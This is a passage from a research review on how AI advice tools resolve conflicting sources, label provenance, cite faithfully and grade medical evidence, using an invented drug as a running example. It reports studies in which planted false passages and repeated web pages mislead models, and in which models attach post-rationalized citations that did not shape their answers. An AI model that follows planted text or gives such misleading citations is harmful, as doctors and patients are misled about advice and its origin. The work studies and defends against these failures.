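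A third prompt warned that the passage might be misleading and told the model to put its own knowledge first. It restored 546 of the 552 correct answers that GPT-5.1 had abandoned under Verify, with almost no loss of accuracy on true passages. But this approach depends on the model having the right answer in memory, and o4-mini still adopted 75.2% of the false answers about the later events. Gemini 3 Flash both wrote the passages and graded the responses. A second model's grades matched most of these, but no person checked them.

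### Strict and soft source policies

A designer who wants an ontology-first tool might write that rule into the prompt. *RAG-Stress* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of such an instruction when the document is wrong. The strict policy makes the documents "the primary source of truth" and tells the model to answer from them even if they appear mistaken. The soft policy lets the model use the documents but prefer its own knowledge when they conflict with well-known facts.

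The team took documents that supported the right answer and edited one statement in each so that it supported a particular wrong answer. Fifteen systems answered from the original and the edited versions. The main measure counts only questions that a system had answered correctly without any documents:

misleading rate = questions on which the system switched to the planted answer / questions it had answered correctly without documents

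The strict policy produced a higher misleading rate for every system on three sets of general questions, with an average gap of 10.9 to 13.5 percentage points. The results were similar on questions from the US medical licensing exam:

| System | Misleading rate, strict | Misleading rate, soft | Correct with unedited documents, strict / soft |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 21.4% | 9.8% | 96.8% / 95.8% |
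| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18.7% | 8.2% | 96.2% / 88.7% |
| Seven commercial-scale models, average | 24.0% | 11.1% | 91.4% / 89.6% |
| Four smaller open models, average | 40.3% | 23.4% | 80.1% / 79.4% |
| Four models trained to search, average | 49.9% | 40.1% | 84.8% / 84.8% |

With unedited documents, the strict policy raised the seven larger models' scores by 1.9 points on average, with effects ranging from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.5. But it also roughly doubled the damage from a wrong document in these models. Under the soft policy, a wrong document still changed about one in ten correct answers.

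The misleading rate also depended on where the planted answer appeared in the document. Averaged over all fifteen systems, the rate was highest when the answer came near the end. A closer test of two models supported this finding under the strict policy but did not confirm the ranking of the other positions.

These rates are much lower than Jeripity Venkata's, probably because the tests differed. Zhou and colleagues counted only questions that the system could answer unaided. They also left the other documents in the prompt unedited, and some of these may have supported the right answer.

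In a curated tool, the soft policy can also lead the model to favor outdated facts. If a regulator lowers a dose limit after the model's training, the old limit is the "well-known" fact that the model is prompted to prefer. Zhou and colleagues tested how often correct documents fixed wrong answers, using 500 trivia questions and two models with 8 billion parameters, and found no clear difference between the policies. But trivia questions rarely involve recently changed facts.

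### When two documents contradict each other

A prompt may contain both the curated entry and the web page, each labelled with its source. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested how much these labels matter, using invented facts so that models could not rely on knowledge from training. The test used 7,440 pairs of tables about fictional people, buildings, companies and other subjects. The tables in each pair differed in one value, such as a date of birth, and both values were plausible. The sources were invented government agencies, newspapers, named individuals and social media users. Thirteen open-weight models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, had to choose between the two values.

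The researchers measured how far the source labels shifted each model's choice:

SP = P(A | C′) − P(A | C)

P(A | C) is the probability that the model gives to answer A when neither table has a source. P(A | C′) is the probability when table A has one source and table B another. Suppose a model gives A a probability of 0.5 without sources, and 0.65 when A comes from a civil registry and B from a social media user. Its preference for the registry is then 0.15, or 15 percentage points. Because models also tend to favour a position, the researchers showed every pair in both orders and averaged the results.

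Overall, the models ranked government first, newspapers second, and individuals and social media users last. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. All of them favoured newspapers with a higher circulation and accounts with more followers. This order is a reasonable starting point for a tool that ranks regulators above websites, but the study did not include a curated knowledge base as a source, so its results do not show where a model would rank one.

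Asking a model which source it prefers does not reliably show which one it will follow. Schuster and colleagues compared stated preferences with actual choices in 195 combinations of model and source pair. In 38 of them, the model significantly preferred one source when asked and the other when choosing between facts. Most of the models also tended to pick a value rather than leave a conflict unresolved. When the prompt added the option "Can't be answered" and gave no information about sources, nine of the 13 models assigned that option an average probability of 20% or less, although nothing in the prompt favoured either value.

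#### Repetition reverses the ranking

Repeating a claim overturned the models' preference for government sources. When the prompt contained the government table once and one social media user's table twice, all 13 models favoured the social media user. The repetition shifted the preference by 30.0 points on average, although it added no new source or evidence. Identical tables from two different users shifted it by 33.9 points.

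When the researchers printed the table once and named both users above it, the shift was only 6.2 points and the models kept their preference for government. This suggests the models were responding mainly to the repeated text rather than to the number of sources. Several copies of one web page would therefore have an advantage over a curated entry that appears once, much as they did over the regulator's notice under ArgEval's formula.

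An instruction to weigh the credibility of the sources and ignore simple repetition reduced the effect, but usually not by enough to restore the original ranking. Schuster and colleagues therefore fine-tuned a small model, Gemma 3 4B, to give the same answer with and without repetition. The original model served as a fixed "teacher" (T) for an adjustable copy, the "student" (S). Training minimised this quantity:

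L = 0.2 · D(T(U), S(U)) + 0.8 · D(T(U), S(R))

U is a prompt without repetition, and R is the same prompt with one table repeated. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities departs from another. The first term keeps the student close to the original model on ordinary prompts. The second term carries more weight and penalises the student if repetition moves it away from the teacher's answer to U.

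The researchers trained the model on newspaper and individual sources and tested it on government and social media sources, also adding a prompt about credibility. In conflicts between a government source and a table with no source, the effect of repetition fell by 79.2%, from 45.9 points to 9.6. The model's preference for the government source fell from 29.6 points to 21.5, or 72.5% of its original size. In conflicts between government and social media sources, the effect of repetition fell by 78.3%.

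Training can reduce the bias, but the researchers tried this remedy on only one small model, with tidy tables and two possible answers. They acknowledge that removing duplicates would also have worked in their setting. In a real collection, duplicates are harder to find because websites reword what they copy.

### Telling the model why the sources disagree

Choosing a winner is the wrong response to some disagreements. Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, collected 458 questions with an average of 9.2 web search results each. Expert annotators sorted the questions into five types, and the researchers defined the response that each type calls for:

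| Type | Questions | Example | Expected response |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 161 | When did the *Titanic* set sail? | Answer directly |
| Complementary information | 115 | Is public transport faster than driving in cities? | Combine the answers |
| Conflicting opinions or research | 115 | Is fasting beneficial for people with diabetes? | Present the debate neutrally |
| Outdated information | 62 | How many countries have recognised same-sex marriage? | Prefer the latest figure |
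| Misinformation | 5 | When did season 5 of *Prison Break* come out? | Ignore the wrong source |

With an ordinary prompt, six model configurations from 2024 and 2025 gave the expected kind of response to 64% of the questions on average. Telling them the correct type raised this to 89%, but a real tool has to work out the type itself. When the models predicted the type before answering, the average rose 9 points above the ordinary prompt. When they did both in a single step, the paper's text reports a gain of 5.5 points, although its scores for the individual models give an average gain of 6.8.

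Predicting the type of conflict first helped Gemini 2.5 Flash with extended reasoning almost entirely on questions with conflicting opinions, where its share of suitable responses rose from 36.2% to 73.3%. On questions without a conflict, the share fell slightly, from 78.4% to 74.7%. An LLM judged the responses and agreed with people on 89% of a sample.

The remaining gap comes largely from wrong predictions. Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?*, tested 11 classifiers that return a probability for each type of conflict without writing text. The classifiers identified between 50.0% and 67.0% of the types correctly, at a small fraction of the cost of an LLM. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a current LLM, reached 70.0%.

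In the team's further tests, removing the publication dates from the search results made no significant difference to any classifier's accuracy, and neither did adding a ranking by date. The classifiers seem to recognise outdated pages by their content, such as the word "former", so a dated exception like the one for drug X needs a program that compares dates.

In the other test, the researchers rewrote one search result to state a wrong answer and left the rest unchanged. Gemini 3.8 Flash labelled only 52.1% of these cases as misinformation, and the classifiers labelled between 7.3% and 66.7%. However, most of the classifiers gave misinformation a higher probability when there was a planted error, so a lower threshold for flagging it could catch more of these errors.

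Whether predicted types improve the final answer is also uncertain. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, predicted types raised the share of suitable responses from 87.9% to 91.6%. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the judge, the share was 91.1% without predicted types and 89.7% with them, not a significant difference. The correct types helped according to both judges.

### Acknowledging a contradiction without acting on it

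A model may point out a conflict between sources and still give bad advice. For *Detecting Is Not Resolving*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) wrote six four-turn conversations on health, technical safety, finance and the environment. At each turn, the program retrieved five documents from a collection and kept all the earlier ones in the prompt. The researchers had planted misleading content in 30% of the collection. The user asked the model to reconcile the evidence in the third turn and asked what to do in the fourth.

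Qwen2.5-7B acknowledged a contradiction in 51% of its third-turn answers, the most of the four main models, and an automated judge rated 67% of its final recommendations as dangerous. Mistral-7B acknowledged a contradiction in only 12% and had the lowest rate of dangerous recommendations, at 18%. Within each model, acknowledging the conflict made almost no difference to the rate of dangerous advice, which changed by no more than about two percentage points in a sample of 450 pairs of responses labelled by two people. In a typical failure, the model noted the conflicting evidence and then recommended the dangerous option.

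Prompts made models mention conflicts more often, but did not reliably make their advice safer. A prompt allowing Qwen2.5-7B to express uncertainty raised its rate of acknowledging conflicts from 51% to 87% and cut its rate of dangerous recommendations from 15% to 8%, according to human raters. The same prompt made Llama-3-8B give dangerous recommendations more often, according to an automated judge, and none of the other prompts helped that model.

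The study has serious limits. Its core results come from open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. A 3-billion-parameter model judged most of the experiments, and its agreement with people was barely better than chance (a kappa of 0.12, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). It rated 41% of a sample as dangerous, compared with 15% for people, often because it misclassified a discussion of risk as a recommendation. The study also measured acknowledgement crudely, by searching for keywords, and "however" alone accounted for 41% to 68% of the matches.

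Yu and colleagues also conclude that the problem gets worse as models grow, because the rate of dangerous advice rose from 55% to 94% across four sizes of Qwen2.5. But they used a different judge for the largest model, one that overestimated danger even more. The human labels show the same trend but include few relevant cases. The finding may not apply to stronger models, since under the ordinary prompt the judge rated almost none of the final answers from GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini as dangerous. With a prompt to reconcile the evidence first, the rates rose to 7.4% for GPT-4o and 38.9% for GPT-4o-mini, although the judge may have reacted to the extra discussion of risk. The human labels support the narrower conclusion that when a model acknowledges a conflict, this is no evidence that its recommendation takes the conflict into account.

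### What a prompt can do and what needs code

A prompt that lists all three doses for drug X and asks the model to prefer the regulator's will often work. But the result can depend on the wording of the instruction, the order of the documents and how many copies of the website the search returned. If code applies the precedence rule first and puts only the 20 mg limit into the prompt, the prompt contains no rejected dose for the model to choose.

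Code can also prepare the evidence by merging copies of a claim into one entry that lists all its sources. This layout kept Schuster and colleagues' models from favoring claims because they were repeated. In a long conversation, code can delete a rejected document so that it does not reappear in the next prompt. Yu and colleagues tried a rule that gave clean documents priority in the stored collection, and the rate of dangerous advice, as scored by an automated judge, fell by 17% for Qwen2.5-7B and 29% for Llama-3-8B. A real tool would need to know which documents are clean, and a curated base can help with that.

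Code cannot remove what the model learned in training. If a real drug had a dose limit of 40 mg for many years, the model may write 40 even when the prompt contains only 20. The program therefore also has to compare the dose in the answer with the selected value. If they differ, it can block the answer or ask for a new one. This check is fairly simple for a number, but much harder for a sentence about which patients should avoid the drug.

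The prompt is better suited to deciding how the answer should treat the evidence. It can instruct the model to present both sides, as ARCagent's prompt does, or to decline to answer. It can also set a strict or soft policy, but neither suits every entry. A strict policy suits an entry that a curator checked last month. If nobody has checked the entry for three years, a strict policy could repeat an outdated dose, and a soft one could replace it with an equally old dose from the model's memory. In that case, the tool should warn the reader or withhold the figure. A program could choose how to treat each entry based on the date of its last check.

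None of these studies compared a rule in the prompt with the same rule in code, so the size of the advantage is unknown. Evidence on the strongest models of 2026 is also limited. *RAG-Stress* includes GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, but it used fixed documents and short answers. The findings on source rankings and repetition come from older open models that answered without step-by-step reasoning. A stronger model that can run its own searches might detect that five pages are copies, or search for the regulator's original notice. It might also reject correct curated entries more often if it has more confidence in what it learned in training.

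## Labelling each statement with its origin

Suppose the tool has settled the conflict over drug X and gives a maximum daily dose of 20 mg. A doctor who remembers 40 mg will want to know where the new figure comes from. A provenance label can show this if it is detailed enough and attached to the right statement.

### What a label can record

The simplest label gives only the kind of source, such as ontology, journal article, web page or model. With it, a doctor can tell whether a dose came from a curated source or an unknown author, but can't check the dose against the source. The label needs to identify both the document and the passage, because a doctor given only a link to a long guideline would have to search for the relevant sentence.

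A label also needs to identify the version of its source. *PROV Model Primer* (Gil and Miles, 2013) describes a reader who quotes a fact from an online article, after which the author changes the fact. The author still sees one article, but for the reader there are now two, and only the older one contains the quotation. A label that gives only a web address doesn't show which version was used. Dates help, and a curated entry needs two, the date an editor wrote it and the date somebody last checked it.

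A label can also name the reviewer, grade the strength of the research and record how the statement arose. The program may have copied the statement word for word, a reasoner may have inferred it from several facts, or the model may have added it from memory. An inferred statement has no single passage to link to, so its label should list the facts behind it. A statement from the model's memory should be labelled "no source".

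### PROV and nanopublications

PROV is a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard for recording how something came to exist. It has three basic elements. An entity is a thing, such as a document or a dataset. An activity is a process that uses entities and produces new ones. An agent is a person, organisation or program with some responsibility for the activity.

In Gil and Miles's example, a blogger called Betty suspects an error in a newspaper's chart of crime figures. She can see from the provenance record that the chart came from a government dataset, that one activity grouped the figures by region and another drew the chart, and that a man called Derek carried out both for a company called Chart Generators. Betty therefore knows each step that could have introduced the error and whom to ask about it.

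A nanopublication applies the same idea to a single claim. *The anatomy of a nanopublication* describes it as a core scientific statement with its context, a format intended to make such statements easier to find and attribute. In *Provenance-Driven Nanopublications*, Menotti, Marchesin and colleagues describe its four parts: the assertion, its provenance, information about the nanopublication itself, and a head that links the other three. They count more than 10 million public nanopublications, and the format is most common in the life sciences.

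Suppose a curator has now read the regulator's notice and corrected the entry for drug X. A simplified record, without the head, could look like this:

```
ASSERTION
  drug X, adults: maximum daily dose = 20 mg

PROVENANCE
  assertion       wasDerivedFrom      sentence 4
  sentence 4      wasQuotedFrom       safety notice, version 1, February 2026
  safety notice   wasAttributedTo     the regulator
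  assertion       wasGeneratedBy      entry update
  entry update    wasAssociatedWith   curator 12
  assertion       wasRevisionOf       "40 mg", last checked March 2023
  evidence grade  none (regulatory decision)

PUBLICATION INFORMATION
  record created July 2026 by curator 12
```

The relations in the middle column come from PROV. The evidence grade is an extra field because PROV describes how things were made and has no scale for research quality.

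A standard nanopublication gives its claim one source. In an example from Menotti and colleagues, ten publications might support a link between the gene BRAF and a type of tumour, while two dispute it. Their extension, PROV-K, adds a part that lists supporting and conflicting sources. They used it to publish 197,511 claims about genes and cancer. With PROV-K, the record for drug X could also list the website that still gives 80 mg.

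Plain PROV cannot express that disagreement directly. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of record-keeping for AI agents, explains that deciding whether a source supports or contradicts a claim requires comparing their meanings, while PROV mostly covers how one thing was produced from another. A PROV record can therefore be complete and correct even when the sentence it describes misrepresents its source.

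Records of origin also have to stay attached when information is passed on. *PROV-AGENT* (2025) extends PROV to chains of AI agents, where one agent's mistake can become the next one's input. If the first agent passes on a dose without its "web page" label, the second has no way to restore the label.

### Three ways to attach a label

A record like the one for drug X describes an entry in the knowledge base, but the tool still has to link that record to a sentence in the answer. The model can write citations as it generates the answer, ordinary code can carry an identifier from the retrieved item to the output, or a second step can match finished sentences to sources. Designers can also combine these methods.

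*Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), a survey, reports that 58% of published methods that use external evidence give the model its sources before it writes the answer, while 18% look for evidence afterwards.

#### The model cites as it writes

Here the prompt tells the model to put a passage number after each claim, as in Bal and Puhan's test. This takes a single pass and works with almost any model, but as *C²-Cite* (2026) notes, it relies on the model to follow the format precisely. The model may leave out a citation or attach it to the wrong part of the sentence. In an example from *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024), the user asked how long a character in a novel was in a coma. The model cited documents for the novel's title, which was already in the question, but not for the length of the coma.

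A less visible failure, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalization, occurs when a model forms its answer first and then finds a citation for it. For example, a model may state from memory that Berlin is the capital of Germany and then cite any passage that mentions Berlin. The passage had no part in the answer, even if it names the capital and the citation is therefore correct. If the passage is about Berlin's nightlife, the citation is also wrong.

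They therefore call a citation faithful only if it meets three conditions:

- the cited document is among those the model retrieved
- the document supports the statement
- the document had a causal effect on the statement

Readers can check the first two but can't see the third. Khan and Bhuyan (2026) tested for it in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*. They had a model answer questions from five passages and end each sentence with one citation. They then copied four consecutive words from a sentence in its answer into a passage that the sentence had not cited, and ran the model again.

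In one case the model had correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, citing an article about Ledger. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of an animated Batman episode. The model gave the same answer but cited that summary, although the article about Ledger was still in the prompt.

Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, moved its citation to the altered passage for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of its claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on a set based on web pages. The added words caused these changes, because the prompts were otherwise identical and the model was set to give the same output each time. Khan and Bhuyan conclude that about one citation in seven is unfaithful on the Wikipedia questions. That rate fits two of the three sets, but the conclusion is a strong reading of a test that measures how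 easily copied words attract a citation, since nobody plants such words in ordinary use.

Wallat and colleagues used an earlier version of the test and a much larger model, and reported post-rationalization in up to 57% of citations. According to Khan and Bhuyan, the earlier version counted only answers in which the planted words reappeared, so the two rates are not comparable.

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other teams had trained from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct final answers. None was clearly more faithful than the original model, and one was slightly worse. The test was large enough to detect a difference of about seven percentage points, so a smaller improvement remains possible.

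#### Code carries the identifier

Code can prevent invented references by supplying the web addresses itself, so that the model doesn't have to write them. Sarvari, Al-fagih and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges and Solutions in Applying Large Language Models to Guideline-Based Management Planning*, built a prototype on StatPearls, a peer-reviewed medical reference. They downloaded 9,559 files, named each one after its title, and kept a table that maps each file name to its web address.

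GPT-4.1 reads a patient's record and lists possible diagnoses. For each diagnosis, the program retrieves the four closest passages. GPT-4.1 then writes a treatment plan with citations. Code uses the table to turn each citation into a link, so every link leads to a real StatPearls article.

The model still selects which article to cite for each sentence, so it can cite the wrong one or add a citation to a statement that came from its training. The label is also coarse, because passages can be up to 4,000 tokens long (several printed pages) and the link opens the whole article. The program searches a copy from 2 March 2025, and the linked page may have changed since then.

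Sarvari and colleagues ran 21 invented cases three times each, and 62 of the 63 plans met all four criteria. The other plan failed because citation 3 appeared before citation 2. This result is encouraging about the links, but members of the team wrote the cases and a language model judged the plans. None of the criteria required a separate check of each sentence against the passage it cited.

The same team's tool for medical billing codes shows that a valid identifier can still be the wrong one. A model describes each diagnosis in words, and a vector search finds the ten closest entries in the official list, so every code the tool returns exists. On 958 hospital admissions, the tool proposed an average of 143 codes per admission but found only 20.6% of the codes that the hospital had billed, compared with 18.0% when the model wrote the codes itself.

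Code gives a stronger guarantee when it copies the content along with the identifier. If a template takes "20 mg" and the notice's reference number from the same database row, the model cannot pair the dose with another source. This works well for doses and dates, but the model has to write free text to explain why the regulator lowered the limit.

#### A second step matches sentences to sources

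In the third method, a program takes the finished answer and searches for text that supports each sentence. This method works with any model and can spend more effort on each citation. An early example from security is *ProveRAG* (Fayyazi, Zuzak and colleagues, 2024), a system that explains newly discovered software flaws. GPT-4o-mini summarises the flaw's page in the US National Vulnerability Database and the pages it links to, including entries in a public catalogue of software weaknesses. It then uses these summaries to explain how an attacker could exploit the flaw and how to fix it.

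The same model then compares its answer with the original pages. It marks information as supported, invented or missing, and shows the matching text from both with a reason. The check for missing information is an advantage over citations, which can only be attached to something the answer contains. Fayyazi and colleagues report accuracy of over 99% for exploitation and 97% for fixes. But a model that misunderstands a page while writing may misunderstand it again while checking, so a different model or a person would make a better reviewer.

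Even a perfect match between a sentence and a source does not prove that the sentence came from that source. Wallat and colleagues call citations added in this way unfaithful by design, because the search for evidence happens after the model has decided what to write. Other methods trace sources through the model's internal signals, such as its attention patterns. According to *C²-Cite*, these methods give finer detail but require more computing.

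Whether a label needs to record a statement's true origin depends on what the label is for. A doctor who wants to verify the 20 mg limit needs a passage that supports it, and it makes little difference whether the program found that passage before or after it wrote the answer. A curator who wants to fix an error needs the true origin, because if the model wrote 40 mg from memory and a second step attached the matching ontology entry, correcting that entry will not change the next answer.

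A sensible combination is to give each passage an identifier, let the model cite only those identifiers, and have code fill in the title, version and date. A second model then checks each sentence against its passage. If the passage does not support the sentence, the program should replace the citation with "no source found" rather than search for a passage that fits better.

### When one sentence has two origins

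So far each sentence has had one source. Suppose the ontology's entry on drug X records that patients take it once a day and that enzyme E breaks it down. An unchecked website contains the claim that another invented medicine, drug Y, blocks enzyme E. The model writes, "Patients take drug X once a day, and drug Y may raise its level in the blood." The program can label this sentence in four steps.

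1. Split the sentence into claims that can stand alone. The first half and the second half are separate claims.
2. Look for each claim in the sources. The ontology contains the first, which gets the label "ontology". Neither source contains the second.
3. Find out how the remaining claim arose. It follows from two facts together, the one about enzyme E in the ontology and the one about drug Y on the website, so its label should begin with "inferred". If a reasoner drew the conclusion, the label can name the rule. If the model drew it, the label should say so.
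4. Combine the labels of the two facts.

There are several rules for the last step, and they give different results.

#### Lowest trust wins

Security engineers have long labelled data as trusted or untrusted and tracked the labels through a program. Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, explain the usual rule, which gives the output the least trusted label of any input. If the information about drug Y came from an untrusted website, a conclusion about how drugs X and Y interact would also be labelled untrusted. This is right, because the conclusion fails if the website is wrong about drug Y.

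A language model's input is everything in the prompt, so if the search returns nine curated passages and one web page, the rule makes the whole answer untrusted, including the sentence about taking drug X once a day. Security researchers call this label creep. A tool that searches the web for most questions would soon put the same warning on nearly every answer.

The rule also gives odd results when a label has two parts. Siddiqui and colleagues describe labels that combine reliability with age. Joining a reliable but old document with an unreliable but recent one produces the label "unreliable and old", which fits neither document. That is a safe assumption for a program deciding whether to act, but it gives a reader false information about where a claim came from.

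#### List every contributor

Another rule records all the sources of a conclusion and how they combine. Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen worked out the mathematics for databases in 2007 under the name provenance semirings. Each source fact gets a letter. Multiplying two letters means the conclusion needs both facts, and adding them means either is enough. *Correct Is Not Governed* (2026), a paper on AI agents, cites the idea.

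Let o be the ontology's fact about enzyme E and w the website's claim about drug Y. The interaction has the label:

o × w

Suppose the regulator has also published a notice, r, that reports the interaction directly. There are now two independent routes to the same conclusion:

(o × w) + r

A program can calculate several things from this expression. To find the conclusion's trust level, it replaces multiplication with "take the lower" and addition with "take the higher". If the ontology and the regulator have a trust level of 3 and the website has 1, the first route gets 1 and the second gets 3, so the conclusion gets 3. Without the notice, the conclusion gets 1. The lowest-trust rule would give 1 in both cases, because it ignores that the conclusion no longer depends on the website once the notice is included.

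If the website withdraws its claim, the program sets w to zero. This removes the first route and leaves the label as r, so the warning still stands. Without the notice, the whole expression would be zero and the program would have to withdraw the warning. Copies of the website don't change the trust level either, because five copies add five routes, each worth 1, and the highest value is still 1.

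A database or a reasoner can produce such an expression because it records which facts it used, but a language model keeps no such record. The program has a record only of what was in the prompt, so it would have to multiply together the letters for everything in the prompt, and it should include another letter for the model's own memory. The expression also has no term for a source that disagrees, a gap that PROV-K fills.

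#### Pass on only the influential labels

Siddiqui and colleagues try to find out which inputs mattered. Their method runs in four stages:

1. The model answers with all the documents in the prompt.
2. The program removes the less trusted documents and measures how much less expected the same answer becomes.
3. If the difference is small, the program treats the removed documents as unnecessary.
4. The model answers again from the remaining documents, and this new answer gets the more trusted label.

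The measure is perplexity, which is 1 if the model was certain of every word and rises as the text becomes less expected. If y is the answer, x the question, C all the documents and C′ the trusted ones, the program drops the untrusted documents when:

perplexity(y | x, C′) − perplexity(y | x, C) ≤ λ

Suppose the designers set the tolerance λ to 0.5. Removing the website raises the perplexity of "Patients take drug X once a day" from 1.3 to 1.4, so the sentence can have the ontology's label. For the statement about the interaction with drug Y, perplexity rises from 1.5 to 6.0, so it keeps the website's label.

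Siddiqui and colleagues compared this method with asking the model to predict the right label itself. In a test with AI agents, their method gave a more trusted label in over 85% of cases. Across three datasets, it found the exact label at least 75% of the time. The method assumes that every document's own label is correct and that adding documents never makes the model's answer worse. Siddiqui and colleagues note that the second assumption may not hold, so the method may miss the best label.

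The model's memory creates a further problem for an advice tool. If the model learned in training that drug Y blocks enzyme E, removing the website will hardly change the answer. The interaction would be labelled "ontology", although the ontology contains nothing about drug Y. The method shows that the website was unnecessary, which is enough to keep out a malicious page, but it doesn't show that the remaining documents support the sentence. The tool still has to check that separately.

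| Rule | "Once a day" (in the ontology) | Interaction with drug Y (needs both sources) |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest trust wins | Untrusted, because the website is in the prompt | Untrusted |
| List every contributor | o, if the program knows what the model used | o × w |
| Influential inputs only | Trusted | Untrusted, unless the model already knew about drug Y |

The list is the most useful option for readers, with the weakest source named first: "Inferred by the model from an unchecked web page (June 2026) and an ontology entry (July 2026)". The lowest-trust rule suits automatic decisions better, such as whether a program may add the warning to a patient's record without a person's approval.

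### A grade for the source and a grade for the answer

Some tools also grade the quality of the evidence, because the label "journal article" covers both a large randomised trial and a report on one patient.

Most medical grades derive from GRADE, a method that an informal group of researchers began to develop in 2000. The GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?* explains that the method rates the certainty of the evidence and the strength of a recommendation separately. Assessors can lower the certainty by one or two levels for each of five reasons: bias in the studies, imprecise results, inconsistent findings across studies, evidence that only indirectly fits the question, and signs that some results went unpublished. BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?* warns that nobody can apply the method mechanically, and that two people may reasonably reach different conclusions about the same studies.

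In July 2026, OpenEvidence (2026) launched EvidenceGrade, which automates a version of this for the company's medical search tool. Formal reviews cover only a fraction of doctors' questions, and the company presents the feature as a complement to them. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence launches medical AI copilot feature that grades medical evidence*, the system first decides whether a question is suitable for grading. It then scores the retrieved papers for quality, certainty and relevance, and assigns a letter:

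| Grade | Typical evidence |
|---|---|
| A | Randomised trials, rigorous systematic reviews, well-run cohort studies, or current guidelines with strong recommendations |
| B | Suitable studies with notable limits, such as modest size or indirect outcomes |
| C | Narrative reviews, expert opinion, or stronger studies with several serious limits |
| D | Case reports, laboratory research, or reasoning from biological mechanisms |
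| U | No grade possible |

iatroX's *EvidenceGrade vs GRADE* lists weaknesses that it says OpenEvidence itself describes. A quick search can miss studies, especially negative ones. The system can mistake several papers on the same patients for independent confirmation, or count a trial twice because a cited meta-analysis already includes it. iatroX sells a competing product, but these are familiar difficulties in reviewing research, and an automated search has seconds to deal with them where a GRADE panel has weeks.

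Even a perfect grade would describe the papers, not the text the doctor reads. A model can take an excellent trial in adults and write a recommendation that omits the word "adults", and the evidence would still deserve an A. Zeng and colleagues' test of updated guidelines showed that this risk is realistic. A misplaced citation causes a similar error, because the sentence gets the grade of a paper that does not support it.

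A good answer can also have a weak evidence grade. Trip Database's *From GRADE to AskTrip* (2026) describes a system that scores evidence strength and answer quality separately, each from 1 to 3. One user asked whether 10% salicylic acid in yellow soft paraffin is the same as ordinary petroleum jelly. Evidence strength scored 1 because the search found almost no direct evidence. Answer quality scored 3 because the answer correctly explained the chemical difference and stated that nobody had compared the two directly. Trip Database was still testing the score in April 2026.

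Giving a whole answer a single letter grade also brings back the mixed-origin problem. An answer might state that a drug prevents strokes, based on large trials, and that it is safe in pregnancy, based on a few case reports. The first claim deserves an A and the second a D, so a single grade would misdescribe at least one of them. A pregnant patient needs to know that the evidence for safety is weak, so each statement needs its own grade as well as its own source label.

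## Whether answers stay faithful to trusted references

A source label and an evidence grade show where a statement is supposed to come from, but not whether the answer matches the source. Researchers measure this match in several ways, and an answer can score well on one measure and badly on another.

### Four measures and a worked example

Definitions vary between studies, but these four cover most of what they measure:

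- citation precision = citations that support their sentence / all citations
- citation recall = sentences that their own citations support / all sentences
- groundedness = sentences that any supplied passage supports / all sentences
- agreement = required guideline points that the answer states correctly / all required guideline points

Suppose a search for drug X returns two passages. The regulator's notice gives the 20 mg limit and the reason for it. The ontology entry records that patients take the drug once a day and that enzyme E breaks it down. The model writes five sentences:

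| Sentence | Cites | Cited passage supports it | Either passage supports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The maximum daily dose for adults is 20 mg. | Notice | Yes | Yes |
| Patients take the drug once a day. | Ontology | Yes | Yes |
| The regulator lowered the limit after reports of heart problems. | Ontology | No | Yes |
| Enzyme E breaks the drug down. | Nothing | – | Yes |
| Patients with kidney disease should take half the dose. | Nothing | – | No |

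Two of the three citations support their sentences, so citation precision is 67%. Only those two of the five sentences have a supporting citation, so citation recall is 40%. Groundedness is 80%, because the notice also supports the third sentence, which cites the wrong passage, and the fourth, which cites nothing.

Measuring agreement requires a reference from outside the prompt. Suppose the current guideline makes four points that any answer should include: the 20 mg limit, the single daily dose, a heart tracing before treatment and a warning about drug Y. An answer that includes two of them has 50% agreement and 50% drift, the departure from the trusted reference. This formula doesn't penalise an answer for also inventing advice about kidney disease, so evaluators should count false statements separately.

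An answer can be faithful to its source and still be dangerous. Before the curator corrected the ontology, an answer of 40 mg that cited the old entry would have scored 100% for citation precision, citation recall and groundedness, but zero for agreement on the dose. If the search had missed the notice and the model had recalled the 20 mg limit from training, the answer would have scored 100% for agreement on the dose and zero for groundedness.

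Results also depend on whether evaluators score sentences or whole answers. If each sentence has a 95% chance of being supported, independently of the others, about 77% of five-sentence answers are fully supported, but only about 36% of 20-sentence answers are.

### Real references that do not support the answer

*When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, separates three questions about a citation: whether the source is real, whether it supports the statement it is cited for, and whether it suits the reader's circumstances. A list of links indicates only that the sources exist, and sometimes incorrectly.

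The SourceCheckup program checks whether the pages a model cites support the medical statements in its answer. Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* describes an early version that covered five models and 1,200 questions. According to *When fluency outpaces provenance*, valid links did not ensure fully supported answers in the SourceCheckup tests, even for models with retrieval.

Newer tools seem to have made more progress on the first question than on the second. Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, examined all 4,979 citations that OpenEvidence returned for 150 prompts. They confirmed no fabricated references and found attribution errors in three abstracts, but they did not test whether the references supported the tool's claims.

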